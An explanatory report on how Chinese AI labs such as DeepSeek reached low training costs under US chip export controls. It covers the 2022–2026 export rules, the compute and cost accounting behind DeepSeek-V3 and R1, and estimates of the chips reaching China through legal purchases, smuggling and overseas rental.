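# How Chinese AI labs became efficient under chip restrictions: hardware access, vendor help and algorithmic innovation

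## Chip restrictions, Chinese AI labs and the dispute over DeepSeek's costs

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the chips used to train large AI models. A few Chinese companies, of which DeepSeek is the best known, have since released models nearly as capable as the leading American ones while reporting that they use far less computing power than their American rivals. Analysts dispute how they managed it. Some credit chips that the companies obtained before the rules tightened or by getting around them. Others credit engineering help from Nvidia, the American company that designs most of these chips, or better training methods, or training on the answers of American models. American export policy depends partly on which explanation is right.

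### What the chips do

An AI accelerator is a chip that performs a very large number of multiplications and additions at the same time. Most accelerators are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which engineers first designed to handle 3D visuals in video games, according to The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*. This ability to do many calculations at once also suits language models, which consist of billions of numbers called parameters. To run a model, a computer multiplies the parameters by other numbers that represent the text. Training finds good values for the parameters. The model makes a prediction, software measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly, and the cycle repeats over trillions of words.

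A single chip is too slow and has too little memory to train a model as large as DeepSeek's V3. DeepSeek reported that V3's final training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours, which is more than 300 years on one chip, or about two months on two thousand chips working together. V3 has 671 billion parameters, and at one byte each they would fill the memory of more than eight of the chips that DeepSeek used. The training software needs to store other data as well.

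So developers split the model and the data across thousands of chips, which must exchange intermediate results throughout the run. If the links between chips are slow, expensive chips sit idle. A chip's usefulness for training therefore depends on how fast it does arithmetic, reads its own memory and exchanges data with other chips. Regulators can cap any of these speeds, and a manufacturer can lower just that speed to comply.

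The stages of training also load the chips differently. In pre-training, the model learns from a huge body of text to predict the next fragment of a word. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many attempts at a problem, often in mathematics or programming where software can check the result, and training adjusts its parameters to favour the attempts that succeeded. Much of the computing in this stage goes into generating the attempts, which depends heavily on memory speed. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) says that for a decade developers had improved models mainly by enlarging them and their training data, and that in 2024 reinforcement learning gave them a second way to turn computing power into ability. The resulting "reasoning" models also improve when they spend more computing on each answer, so chips suited to running models began to matter more.

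### The American rules from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export rules, issued the first broad controls on October 7, 2022, to limit China's ability to buy or make advanced chips. The rule covered a chip only if its arithmetic speed and its link speed both reached set limits. Nvidia's H100, then its newest AI chip, reached both. Nvidia then made the H800 for Chinese customers, which kept the H100's arithmetic speed for AI work but cut the speed of the links between chips to less than half. RAND's description of the H800 as matching the H100's performance is true of arithmetic but leaves out the slower links, which DeepSeek's engineers had to work around.

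According to RAND, the Commerce Department saw its mistake within a month but did not correct it until October 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), released on October 17 and effective November 17, dropped the link-speed test, so slowing the links no longer made a fast chip exportable. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* reports that the new rules also covered countries in the Middle East and companies abroad with headquarters in China. Nvidia then designed the H20, this time cutting arithmetic speed and keeping the memory fast. According to RAND, the H20's computing performance is 6.7 times worse than the H100's. That makes it a poor chip for pre-training but a much better one for running a finished model.

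Policy on the H20 changed direction within a few months in 2025. In April Nvidia disclosed that Washington now required a licence for the chip, and sales stopped. In July the company said the administration had promised to grant licences, and in August it agreed to give the US government 15 percent of the revenue. Beijing began to discourage Chinese firms from buying the H20.

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration announced a separate measure, the AI Diffusion Rule, which set a worldwide licence requirement. Nvidia called it "unprecedented and misguided", according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). The Trump administration said in May that it would not enforce the rule. According to Reuters, this left a gap that let data centres multiply in countries such as Singapore, where Chinese companies could rent chips they could not import.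 About a year later, the Commerce Department said it would enforce licence requirements on sales to Chinese-headquartered firms wherever they were, but the guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.

The largest loosening came on December 8, 2025, when, according to the law firm Pillsbury, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the government. The H200 is a standard Nvidia product with more and faster memory than the H100. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the announcement into law on January 15, 2026. Until then, officials had presumed they would refuse a licence. They now judge each application on its merits if the chip has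 less than 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth and less than 21,000 units of "total processing performance".

That second measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. The result is about 16,000 for both the H100 and H200. It is about 36,000 for the B200, from Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, which remains subject to the presumption of refusal. The rule also caps shipments of a product to China at half the volume shipped to American customers, and requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips before export.

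Chinese companies did not receive all the chips that Washington approved for them. Washington approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to licensing data that a House committee released and Reuters reported. But Beijing restricted imports of the H200, and around 600,000 of them were in Hong Kong in November 2026 awaiting entry to the mainland, according to a Reuters dispatch in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. On November 17, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China. Three days later, the H200 was still the most advanced chip that US policy allowed China to buy, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected no change in that policy, as International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks* reported.

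| Chip | What Nvidia reduced | When it could legally be sold to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | Nothing | Freely until October 2022 |
| H100 | Nothing | Not under the October 2022 rule; below the ceilings for case-by-case licences since January 2026 |
| H800 | Speed of links between chips | From its launch in 2023 until the October 2023 rule |
| H20 | Arithmetic speed (memory stayed fast) | Freely from 2024 to April 2025; under licence since August 2025 |
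| H200 | Nothing | Under licence, after the December 2025 announcement and the January 2026 rule |
| Blackwell | Nothing | Never |

The newest restriction covers who uses a chip as well as where it goes. On November 16, 2026, the bureau released an interim rule on remote access, due to take effect three days later. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that it knows will give Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. That is equivalent to roughly 750 H100s, a small cluster by current standards. The rule can also apply to chips already installed if a data centre later starts renting them out in this way. The bureau also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries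 for which advanced chip exports need a licence, and formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule.

Congress may tighten the restrictions further. Eastland reported in early December 2026 (*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*) that leaders of both chambers had agreed to attach three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment to the annual defence bill. The defence bill had not yet passed.

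### The labs, and January 2025

DeepSeek is a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer; Liang Wenfeng founded both. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models. MiniMax, in Shanghai, develops language models alongside video and voice products. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM series. Alibaba, the e-commerce group, develops the Qwen models, which many other developers build on. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has a large model programme and far more money than the start-ups. Many of the best-known Chinese models are "open-weight", meaning anyone can download the parameters, so outsiders can test and inspect them in ways they can't with most leading American models.

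The dispute began with two DeepSeek releases. In December 2024, the company released V3 and reported that training it had cost $5.6 million. That figure covered chip time for the final training run but not earlier experiments. RAND placed V3 at the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model it built by training V3 with reinforcement learning, at about 4 percent of the price of OpenAI's comparable model, o1.

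The reaction was far larger than any a Chinese lab had caused before. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and on January 27 the NASDAQ index fell by more than 3 percent, as Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) reported two days later. Investors had priced American technology companies on the assumption that advanced AI needs enormous spending on chips. DeepSeek put that assumption in doubt because it seemed to have spent only a few million dollars.

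Washington's policy analysts drew opposite lessons from the same releases. Brookings argued that, if DeepSeek's cost claims proved accurate, the controls may have sped up the progress they were meant to slow, because engineers who cannot get more chips must learn to make better use of the ones they have. RAND replied a week later that the controls had barely affected DeepSeek yet. The company had bought 10,000 A100s before the restrictions and had trained V3 on H800s, which the first rule allowed. RAND argued that DeepSeek would have had to make do with H20s if the Commerce Department had closed that gap sooner. Liang had named "the embargo on high-end chips" as his company's main constraint.

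Despite their different conclusions, both pieces accept that DeepSeek's efficiency was substantial, and both mention a black market in chips. They disagree about what DeepSeek would have built with more chips or with fewer, which nobody could observe. A third assessment, the University of Virginia's *DeepSeek's Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025), credited a mix of well-timed hardware purchases, in-house computing expertise and many small improvements in training. That may well be right, but the assessment doesn't estimate how much each factor contributed, which policy depends on.

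### The rival explanations and what hangs on them

By late 2026 the debate had spread from DeepSeek to the whole group of labs and included more possible causes of their efficiency. The first is still hardware access, which now includes smuggling and overseas rental as well as the older stockpiles and the H800s. The second is vendor help, which became part of the public debate in early 2026 through a letter from the chairman of the House China committee about Nvidia's support for DeepSeek. The third is algorithmic innovation, meaning changes in model design, training method or data that achieve the same performance with less computing. RAND cautions that such methods had already been halving the computing needed for a given result about every eight months across the field, so part of what looked like a Chinese achievement may be the normal rate of progress.

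Distillation, training one model on another's outputs, has become the most contentious of the four. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports both claims, which came from three anonymous sources who offered no measurements.

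How well export controls work depends on whether the Chinese labs' results came from chips or methods. If they came from chips, controls work where the government enforces them, and the labs' success mostly reflects late or incomplete enforcement. If they came from methods, controls are less effective because published techniques spread freely across borders.

The remedy also depends on how the labs made their gains. Legally bought H800s suggest that the export limits were badly chosen, and Washington has since changed them. Something like the November 2026 rule would address rented chips, and the location tracking in the proposed Chip Security Act would address smuggled ones. If Nvidia's engineers made a large difference, limits on technical support would matter as well as limits on shipments. If most of the gains came from distillation, the remedy would be to restrict access to American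 models. In July 2026, Bessent threatened to use sanctions and trade blacklisting against firms whose covert distillation amounts to theft of intellectual property.

RAND disputes the second half of that inference. A method that saves computing also helps whoever has the most chips, since an American company can apply it on a much larger cluster and train a stronger model. On this view, there is still a reason to restrict chips even if algorithms alone explain DeepSeek's results, because the controls would keep China from matching the newest models, though not last year's. The argument holds only if extra computing keeps making models more capable and American firms actually adopt what the Chinese labs publish. Brookings sees a longer-term danger in the restrictions, because China would have both advantages if it learned to train efficiently under scarcity and later made its own leading chips.

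One objection to the controls holds whatever the answer is. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long argued that shutting his company out of China gives Huawei, the main Chinese chip designer, a protected home market where it can grow and improve. Huang has an obvious commercial interest in saying so, but The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* judged it the strongest argument against the hawks, even after he conceded under oath in December 2026 that some of Nvidia's chips had reached China.

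## What is being measured when a lab is called efficient

Most arguments about the Chinese labs start from the claim that they did more with less. Less of what is often unclear. Writers use "efficient" for at least five different quantities, and a lab can lead on one while trailing on another:

- Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, a single addition or multiplication.
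- GPU-hours count how long the chips ran, however much or little they got done. One chip running for one hour is one GPU-hour.
- The dollar cost of the final training run is usually just GPU-hours multiplied by an hourly price.
- Development compute covers all the computing behind a model, including experiments, failed runs and the making of training data.
- Running cost is what the developer pays to answer users once the model exists.

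If a lab trains a model with half as many operations as a competitor, but on chips half as fast, it uses less training compute but the same number of GPU-hours. Another lab might spend a year on experiments to find a design that needs little compute to train, so its final training run is small but its development costs are high. Comparisons on any of these measures mean little unless the models are about equally good.

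### From operations to GPU-hours

A short formula connects training compute to chip time:

GPU-hours = training compute / (peak speed × utilisation)

Peak speed here is the most operations a chip could do in an hour. NVIDIA puts the H100's peak at 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers. Utilisation is the share of that peak that a training run achieves.

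Large training runs fall well short of the chips' peak speed. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a paper on modelling the performance of AI systems, lists several reasons: slow chips that hold up the rest, uneven workloads, pauses to save progress and chips that slow down when they get hot. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported utilisation of 38 to 43 percent for its largest model. The percentage also depends on what one counts. For Google's PaLM, *MLSYSIM* gives 57.8 percent by one definition and 46.2 percent by another. This is partly because the chips repeated some calculations to save memory, and the repeats count only under the first definition.

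The rival explanations for the Chinese labs' results involve different parts of the formula. Better methods mostly reduce training compute, better chips raise peak speed, and engineering by the lab's own staff or Nvidia's raises utilisation. By RAND's figure, the H20 is 6.7 times slower than the H100, so DeepSeek would have needed about 18 million H20-hours to pre-train V3 at the utilisation it achieved, instead of 2.7 million hours on H800s. The real number would probably be somewhat lower, because a slow chip is easier to keep busy.

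These categories overlap somewhat. Training with 8-bit numbers is a method, but it works by doubling the available peak speed. The H800's slow links are a hardware defect, but they lower utilisation without changing peak speed. Distillation reduces the compute a lab uses itself, while the compute used to train the teacher model is counted as another company's.

The number of chips doesn't appear in the formula. It determines how many days a run takes, and therefore how large a run a lab can attempt and how many experiments it can do alongside. A lab with ten times the chips would not use fewer GPU-hours to train the same model, so a large chip stock barely shows in the GPU-hours of any single run, even if the lab could not have designed the model without it.

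### DeepSeek-V3 beside Llama 3.1 405B

DeepSeek published enough about V3 to put numbers in the formula. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Two of the six come from running the model forward to make a prediction, and four from working backward to find how each parameter should change. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which only a small part of the parameters works on each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), that part is 37 billion out of 671 billion, and the training text came to 14.8 trillion tokens. So:

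6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek reported 2.664 million GPU-hours for this stage. Dividing the operations by those GPU-hours, converted to seconds, gives about 343 trillion operations per second for each chip.

The natural comparison is Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released five months before V3. It uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token. Meta gave its training budget as 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the rule of thumb for the 15.6 trillion tokens recorded in Lockwood's *Llama 3.1*. Meta's model card, reproduced in Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, lists 30.84 million H100-hours for this model and a total of 39.3 million when two smaller models are included. The same division gives 342 trillion operations per second per H100.

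| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters working on each token | 37 billion | 405 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
| Training compute | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| GPU-hours | 2.664 million (H800, pre-training) | 30.84 million (H100) |
| Average speed per chip | 343 trillion operations per second | 342 trillion operations per second |
| Share of the 16-bit peak | 35 percent | 35 percent |
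| Chip time at $2 an hour | $5.3 million | $61.7 million |

Meta used more than eleven times as many GPU-hours, almost entirely because its model needed more compute. Chip speed explains almost none of the difference. Nearly all of the extra compute comes from the number of parameters used for each token, which differs by a factor of eleven, while the amount of training text differs by only about 5 percent.

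The two speeds may be less similar than they appear in the table. Meta measured 380 to 430 trillion operations per second for each chip during training. The average in the table is lower, probably because the model card's hours include interruptions and later stages of training; Meta logged 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs alone. DeepSeek's hours may not include such losses. The company reports 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, and its total is exactly 14.8 times that number, which suggests that it multiplied a steady rate by the amount of text instead of adding up logged hours. If so, V3 should be compared with Meta's steady rate, and its chips ran 10 to 20 percent slower than Llama's. That barely changes the conclusion about the elevenfold gap.

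Outsiders can count V3's parameters because DeepSeek published them, but they have to rely on the company for the number of tokens and GPU-hours. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied a general cost formula to V3's published dimensions and got 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. The reported run is therefore plausible for a model of this design, and explaining it doesn't require a hidden cluster. The check can't detect other runs that DeepSeek didn't report.

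Llama is also a favorable baseline. Lockwood notes that Meta deliberately avoided mixture of experts, so the elevenfold gap partly reflects that design choice. Both models are now dated. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* page ranks Meta's model 169th of the 248 models it tracks, down from second of 67 at its release.

### Why matching speeds don't make engineering unimportant

DeepSeek's engineering made a difference even though the table shows its chips running no faster than Meta's. V3 was a much harder model to run at that speed, and DeepSeek ran it on chips with worse links.

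A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few specialised blocks of parameters, and in V3 those blocks sat on different machines, so the chips had to exchange data constantly. DeepSeek reported that computation and communication took roughly equal time. If the chips had done one and then the other, the run would have taken about twice as long, or some 5.3 million GPU-hours. The engineers wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, that pairs pieces of work so that a chip calculates for one while it exchanges data for the other. They also limited each token to four machines, because the links between machines carried less than a third as much data per second as the links inside them.

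Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, assumed that Chinese labs reach 15 to 35 percent utilisation when pre-training on H800s. This is lower than Epoch's usual assumption because the H800 has weaker connections. V3 is at the top of the range. At 15 percent, its training would have taken about 6.2 million GPU-hours.

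Good engineering therefore plausibly improved efficiency in this run by a factor of about two. That is much less than the factor of eleven from needing less compute, but it is still large, and without it the sparse design would have lost part of its advantage. Neither figure measures what would have happened with weaker engineers. The result could also be rated lower, because V3 did most of its multiplication with 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak is twice as high. Against that peak, 343 trillion operations per second is about 17 percent, rather than 35. The fairest figure is between the two, since DeepSeek kept some sensitive calculations at higher precision.

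### The $5.576 million figure

The number that moved stock markets comes from a small table in DeepSeek's report:

| Stage | H800-hours | At $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $2 is an assumed rental price. According to *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres. The total is therefore an estimate of what the chip time was worth, and nobody paid a bill for that amount. At the $1.50 to $3.00 that Denain and Wu use, the same hours would be worth between $4.2 million and $8.4 million. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* estimated GPU-hours within about 10 percent of DeepSeek's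 but a total of only $2.9 million, because it assumed a lower price for computing.

DeepSeek stated in its report that the costs exclude "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation is a run that removes one ingredient to see how much it contributed.) In the newsletter ChinaTalk in January 2025, policy analysts Heim and Huang wrote that the costs also omit staff time, data acquisition and infrastructure. Patel and colleagues compared the popular reading of the figure to mistaking one item on a bill of materials for the product's whole cost.

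That reading spread anyway, and *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) described $5.6 million as one fiftieth of the cost of comparable models, which would put those models at about $280 million. At the same $2 per GPU-hour, Meta's final training run for Llama would cost about $62 million. That is still a remarkable gap of eleven times, and both figures cover only the final run at the same hourly price.

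### What R1 added

DeepSeek did not give a cost for R1 at first. Patel and colleagues thought the omission was deliberate, and suggested that a figure would have shown that the company had more chips than people believed. The cost was published on September 17, 2025, in a supplement to the peer-reviewed paper in *Nature*, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The updated preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), breaks it down. Training R1-Zero, a first version that learned by reinforcement learning alone, took 101,000 H800-hours. Creating data for supervised training took 5,000, and training R1 itself took 41,000. At $2 an hour, the total of 147,000 hours comes to $294,000.

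The arithmetic is consistent with DeepSeek's description of 512 chips running for 198 hours and then for another 80. Peer reviewers could check the arithmetic but not the company's logs. The total is also smaller than Patel and colleagues expected, since they had argued that generating synthetic data for R1 must have taken a great deal of computing. Either they overestimated the computing needed or much of that work falls outside the three stages in the table. DeepSeek says it first tried its methods on a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model using A100s, and the $294,000 excludes that work because it covers only H800-hours.

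DeepSeek started R1 from V3's base model, so the $294,000 figure for R1 omits the cost of building that model. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* made this clear and added the roughly $6 million for V3. CTV News instead quoted the $294,000 alongside a remark by OpenAI's Sam Altman that "foundational model training" had cost much more than $100 million. Altman was talking about building a base model, so the two figures cover different work.

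V3's cost is also hard to separate from R1's, because DeepSeek used outputs from an R1-series model in V3's post-training. The 5,000 GPU-hours DeepSeek lists for that stage look far too few to include training the R1-series model.

Comparing training compute avoids some of these problems. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1, including its base model, and 4 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's o1. Epoch calls the o1 figure speculative because it assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute in the later stages. A tenfold gap would be close to the one between V3 and Llama, though the evidence for o1 is much weaker than for Llama.

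### What it takes to reach a final run

A lab's whole hardware budget, on the other hand, overstates the cost of one model. Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek's servers required about $1.6 billion in capital spending, including more than $500 million on GPUs, and another $944 million to operate. These estimates do not come from company accounts, and the capital figure seems to have changed, since Deccan Herald reported it as $1.3 billion from the same analysis. DeepSeek also shared the chips with High-Flyer, and the two companies used them for trading and serving customers as well as for research.

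The $1.6 billion would buy a fleet that lasts for years and serves many models, so dividing it by $5.6 million doesn't show how much DeepSeek hid. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* notes that outside estimates for V3 run from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. That wide range probably reflects differences in what each estimate includes more than anything about DeepSeek.

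DeepSeek has never published the development compute behind V3. Two other Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending on research computing when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared those sums with the estimated cost of the final training runs for the models each company released, allowing for a quarter's delay between spending and release.

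| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share that went to final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6 percent |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3 percent |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6 percent |

The totals for the Chinese companies come from their own filings, but the shares are rough estimates. Denain and Wu had to guess at utilisation and prices, and about 40 percent of their total for MiniMax's final runs is an estimate for one video model that could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Z.ai's total leaves out hardware that the company owns. The shares also measure spending rather than operations. Experiments tend to use chips less fully than a carefully prepared final run does, so they may account for a smaller share of operations than of spending. Still, only very large errors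 would make final runs the main expense at any of the three companies.

If DeepSeek's spending followed the same pattern as MiniMax's or Z.ai's, it would have spent about $25 million to $45 million on research computing alongside the $5.6 million final run. This is only an illustration, since DeepSeek may spend quite differently, but it suggests that a sensible range for V3's cost is well above $5.6 million and far below the billion-dollar estimates.

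Some of this spending lowers the cost of the final run. Patel and colleagues report that multi-head latent attention, one of DeepSeek's best-known designs, took a team several months and many GPU-hours of testing to develop. Heim and Huang argue that a lab may need to start with many chips to learn how to use few. If they are right, DeepSeek's final run was cheap partly because of its earlier hardware access, and anyone who compares only final runs will credit methods with savings that also depended on chips. The argument is reasonable, but the labs have published too little about their experiments for anyone to test it.

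American labs can also use less compute for a final training run while expanding overall. Epoch AI found that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, while construction of AI data centres continued.

The smaller Chinese labs do have much less to spend in total. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Anthropic's spending has since grown sharply, to nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. MiniMax and Z.ai are start-ups, however, so their filings don't show how much Alibaba or ByteDance spends.

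### The cost of running the finished model

A model that costs little to train often costs little to run, but not always. Generating a token takes roughly two operations for each parameter used, which is about 74 billion operations for V3 and 810 billion for Llama 3.1 405B. But V3 needs more memory than Llama, because the servers must keep all 671 billion of its parameters loaded even though each token uses only a small fraction of them.

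The cost of an answer also depends on how many tokens the model writes. R1 has the same architecture as V3 and needs the same arithmetic for each token, but it writes long chains of reasoning before it answers. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that R1 sometimes "overthinks" simple questions. An easy question may therefore cost DeepSeek several times as much to answer with R1 as with V3.

Price is a poor measure of efficiency, though many people treated R1's low price as one. Patel and colleagues believed DeepSeek was selling at cost to win customers, whereas OpenAI's prices would normally include a margin. They also pointed out that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, released a month before R1, was cheaper.

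The share of computing costs that goes to running models varies greatly between companies. Heim and Huang wrote that AI companies typically devote 60 to 80 percent of their computing to deployment, but later figures for individual labs are lower. Voronoi's *The Costs of AI Companies*, a sponsored chart and so a weaker source, shows MiniMax spending about $40 million on running models and $140 million on research computing, Z.ai $10 million and $180 million, and Anthropic $2.7 billion and $4.1 billion. Anthropic's research figure agrees with Epoch AI's for 2025. By these figures, running costs were a small part of the two Chinese start-ups' computing bills, perhaps because they had fewer users to serve.

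Efficient inference also reduces the compute needed to train the next model, because reinforcement learning requires generating a lot of text and labs use finished models to write training data for new ones. A lab that generates tokens efficiently can do more of both with the same chips. The savings appear in development compute, where outsiders seldom see them.

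## How many advanced chips Chinese labs can use, and how they get them

No government or company publishes a count of the AI chips that Chinese firms can use. ChinaTalk's spring 2026 article *How Much Compute Does China Have?* is one of the few public attempts to add up the chips obtained through every route. Its total is about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, a unit that counts each chip by its peak speed, so a chip half as fast as an H100 counts as half.

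| Route | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Company filings and sales data |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | Extrapolation from known cases |
| Chips designed in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | Company reports and estimated chip speeds |
| Rental in foreign data centres | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | Reported projects, plus an allowance for unknown ones |
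| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

A companion article worked backwards from the computing that Chinese models would need for training and for serving users, and also reached about 2.8 million. The two authors worked separately, but both estimates are so uncertain that the close match may be partly luck. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* offers a better check on the chips inside China. It reports, from customs records and Chinese production data, that about 10 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up there. Excluding chips rented abroad, ChinaTalk's count is 1.8 million, or 9 percent of its world total of 20 million.

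Counting chips in H100-equivalents leaves out differences in how well they handle particular tasks and how fully they can be used. China bought nearly 1.5 million H20s, which count as 224,000 H100-equivalents, although an H20 is arguably better than an H100 for running trained models. Huawei's chips probably do less useful work than their rated speed suggests, because their software is less mature than Nvidia's and more of their capacity goes unused.

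### Legal purchases

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies bought roughly 198,000 A100s between the chip's release in 2020 and the first controls in October 2022. This is the least certain of the estimates for legally sold chips, because Nvidia sold the A100 worldwide but made its later legal chips only for China. DeepSeek bought 10,000 A100s before the restrictions, about 5 percent of the national total. An A100 has a little under a third of the H100's peak speed, so the 198,000 chips amount to about 62,000 H100-equivalents.

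Chinese customers gained more computing power in the year between the first rule and its correction in October 2023 than in the two years before it. They bought about 121,000 A800s, a version of the A100 with slower links, and 116,000 H800s. Each H800 counts as a full H100-equivalent despite its slower links, because the unit doesn't measure link speed.

Legal supply since April 2025 has depended as much on Beijing as on Washington. In 2026 Chinese authorities made official exceptions to their restrictions for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. ChinaTalk left out pending H200 orders. If the roughly 600,000 licensed H200s waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 reached the mainland, they would add about 600,000 H100-equivalents, more than all the legal purchases in the table.

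ChinaTalk's count also omits Nvidia's gaming cards. Chinese shops could keep selling those below the export limits, and developers can run or adapt small models on them. But gaming cards have much less memory than data-centre chips and no fast links to one another, so they are poorly suited to training large models.

### How Epoch AI estimated smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) has the most detailed estimate of chip smuggling. Its median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were moved into China in violation of the controls by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This figure combines two estimates, one based on the places where chips leave the legal supply chain and the other on the dealers who sell them inside China.

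For the first estimate, Epoch collected allegations from indictments and press investigations. They add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for roughly 90 percent of that:

- US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of selling $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. Epoch counts this as 141,000 H100-equivalents. The indictment gives a specific sum for China only for a few weeks in April and May 2025, when about $510 million worth allegedly went there, and Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* warns against confusing the two figures. No court has convicted the defendants.
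- Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch counts the other 50,000 as 111,000 H100-equivalents. Nobody has shown that all of those chips went to China, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

The figure of nearly 300,000 is a sum of allegations, some of which may be false or overstated, so Epoch discounted it. It assumed that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and that between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips did. It then assumed that about 80 percent of the reporting was accurate. Finally, it scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that journalists and prosecutors had found about 25 percent of the total.

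A rough calculation suggests that the detection rate matters most among these assumptions. The midpoints for the two big cases, plus the smaller ones, total about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Multiplying by 80 percent leaves about 150,000, and dividing by a 25 percent detection rate gives about 610,000. Epoch's simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for every assumption, has a median of 530,000 for this half of the work. With the same midpoints, a detection rate of 10 percent would give 1.5 million and a rate of 80 percent would give 190,000, a spread that covers almost all of Epoch's range.

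The detection rate is therefore the weakest assumption, and Epoch has no direct evidence for it. Epoch based its 25 percent figure partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. It's also not entirely clear what range Epoch used, since the main text gives 10 to 80 percent and a footnote gives 10 to 60 percent.

The second estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters for The Wall Street Journal and The New York Times had each found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024. Epoch assumed 38 to 150 dealers for that year and 20 to 200 for 2025, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, with a higher ceiling for the months in 2025 when H20 sales stopped. It added an allowance for chips that never pass through dealers. The median estimate was 700,000 chips, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The weakest part of the estimate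 is the volume per dealer, which varies by a factor of sixty and relies in large part on what dealers told journalists.

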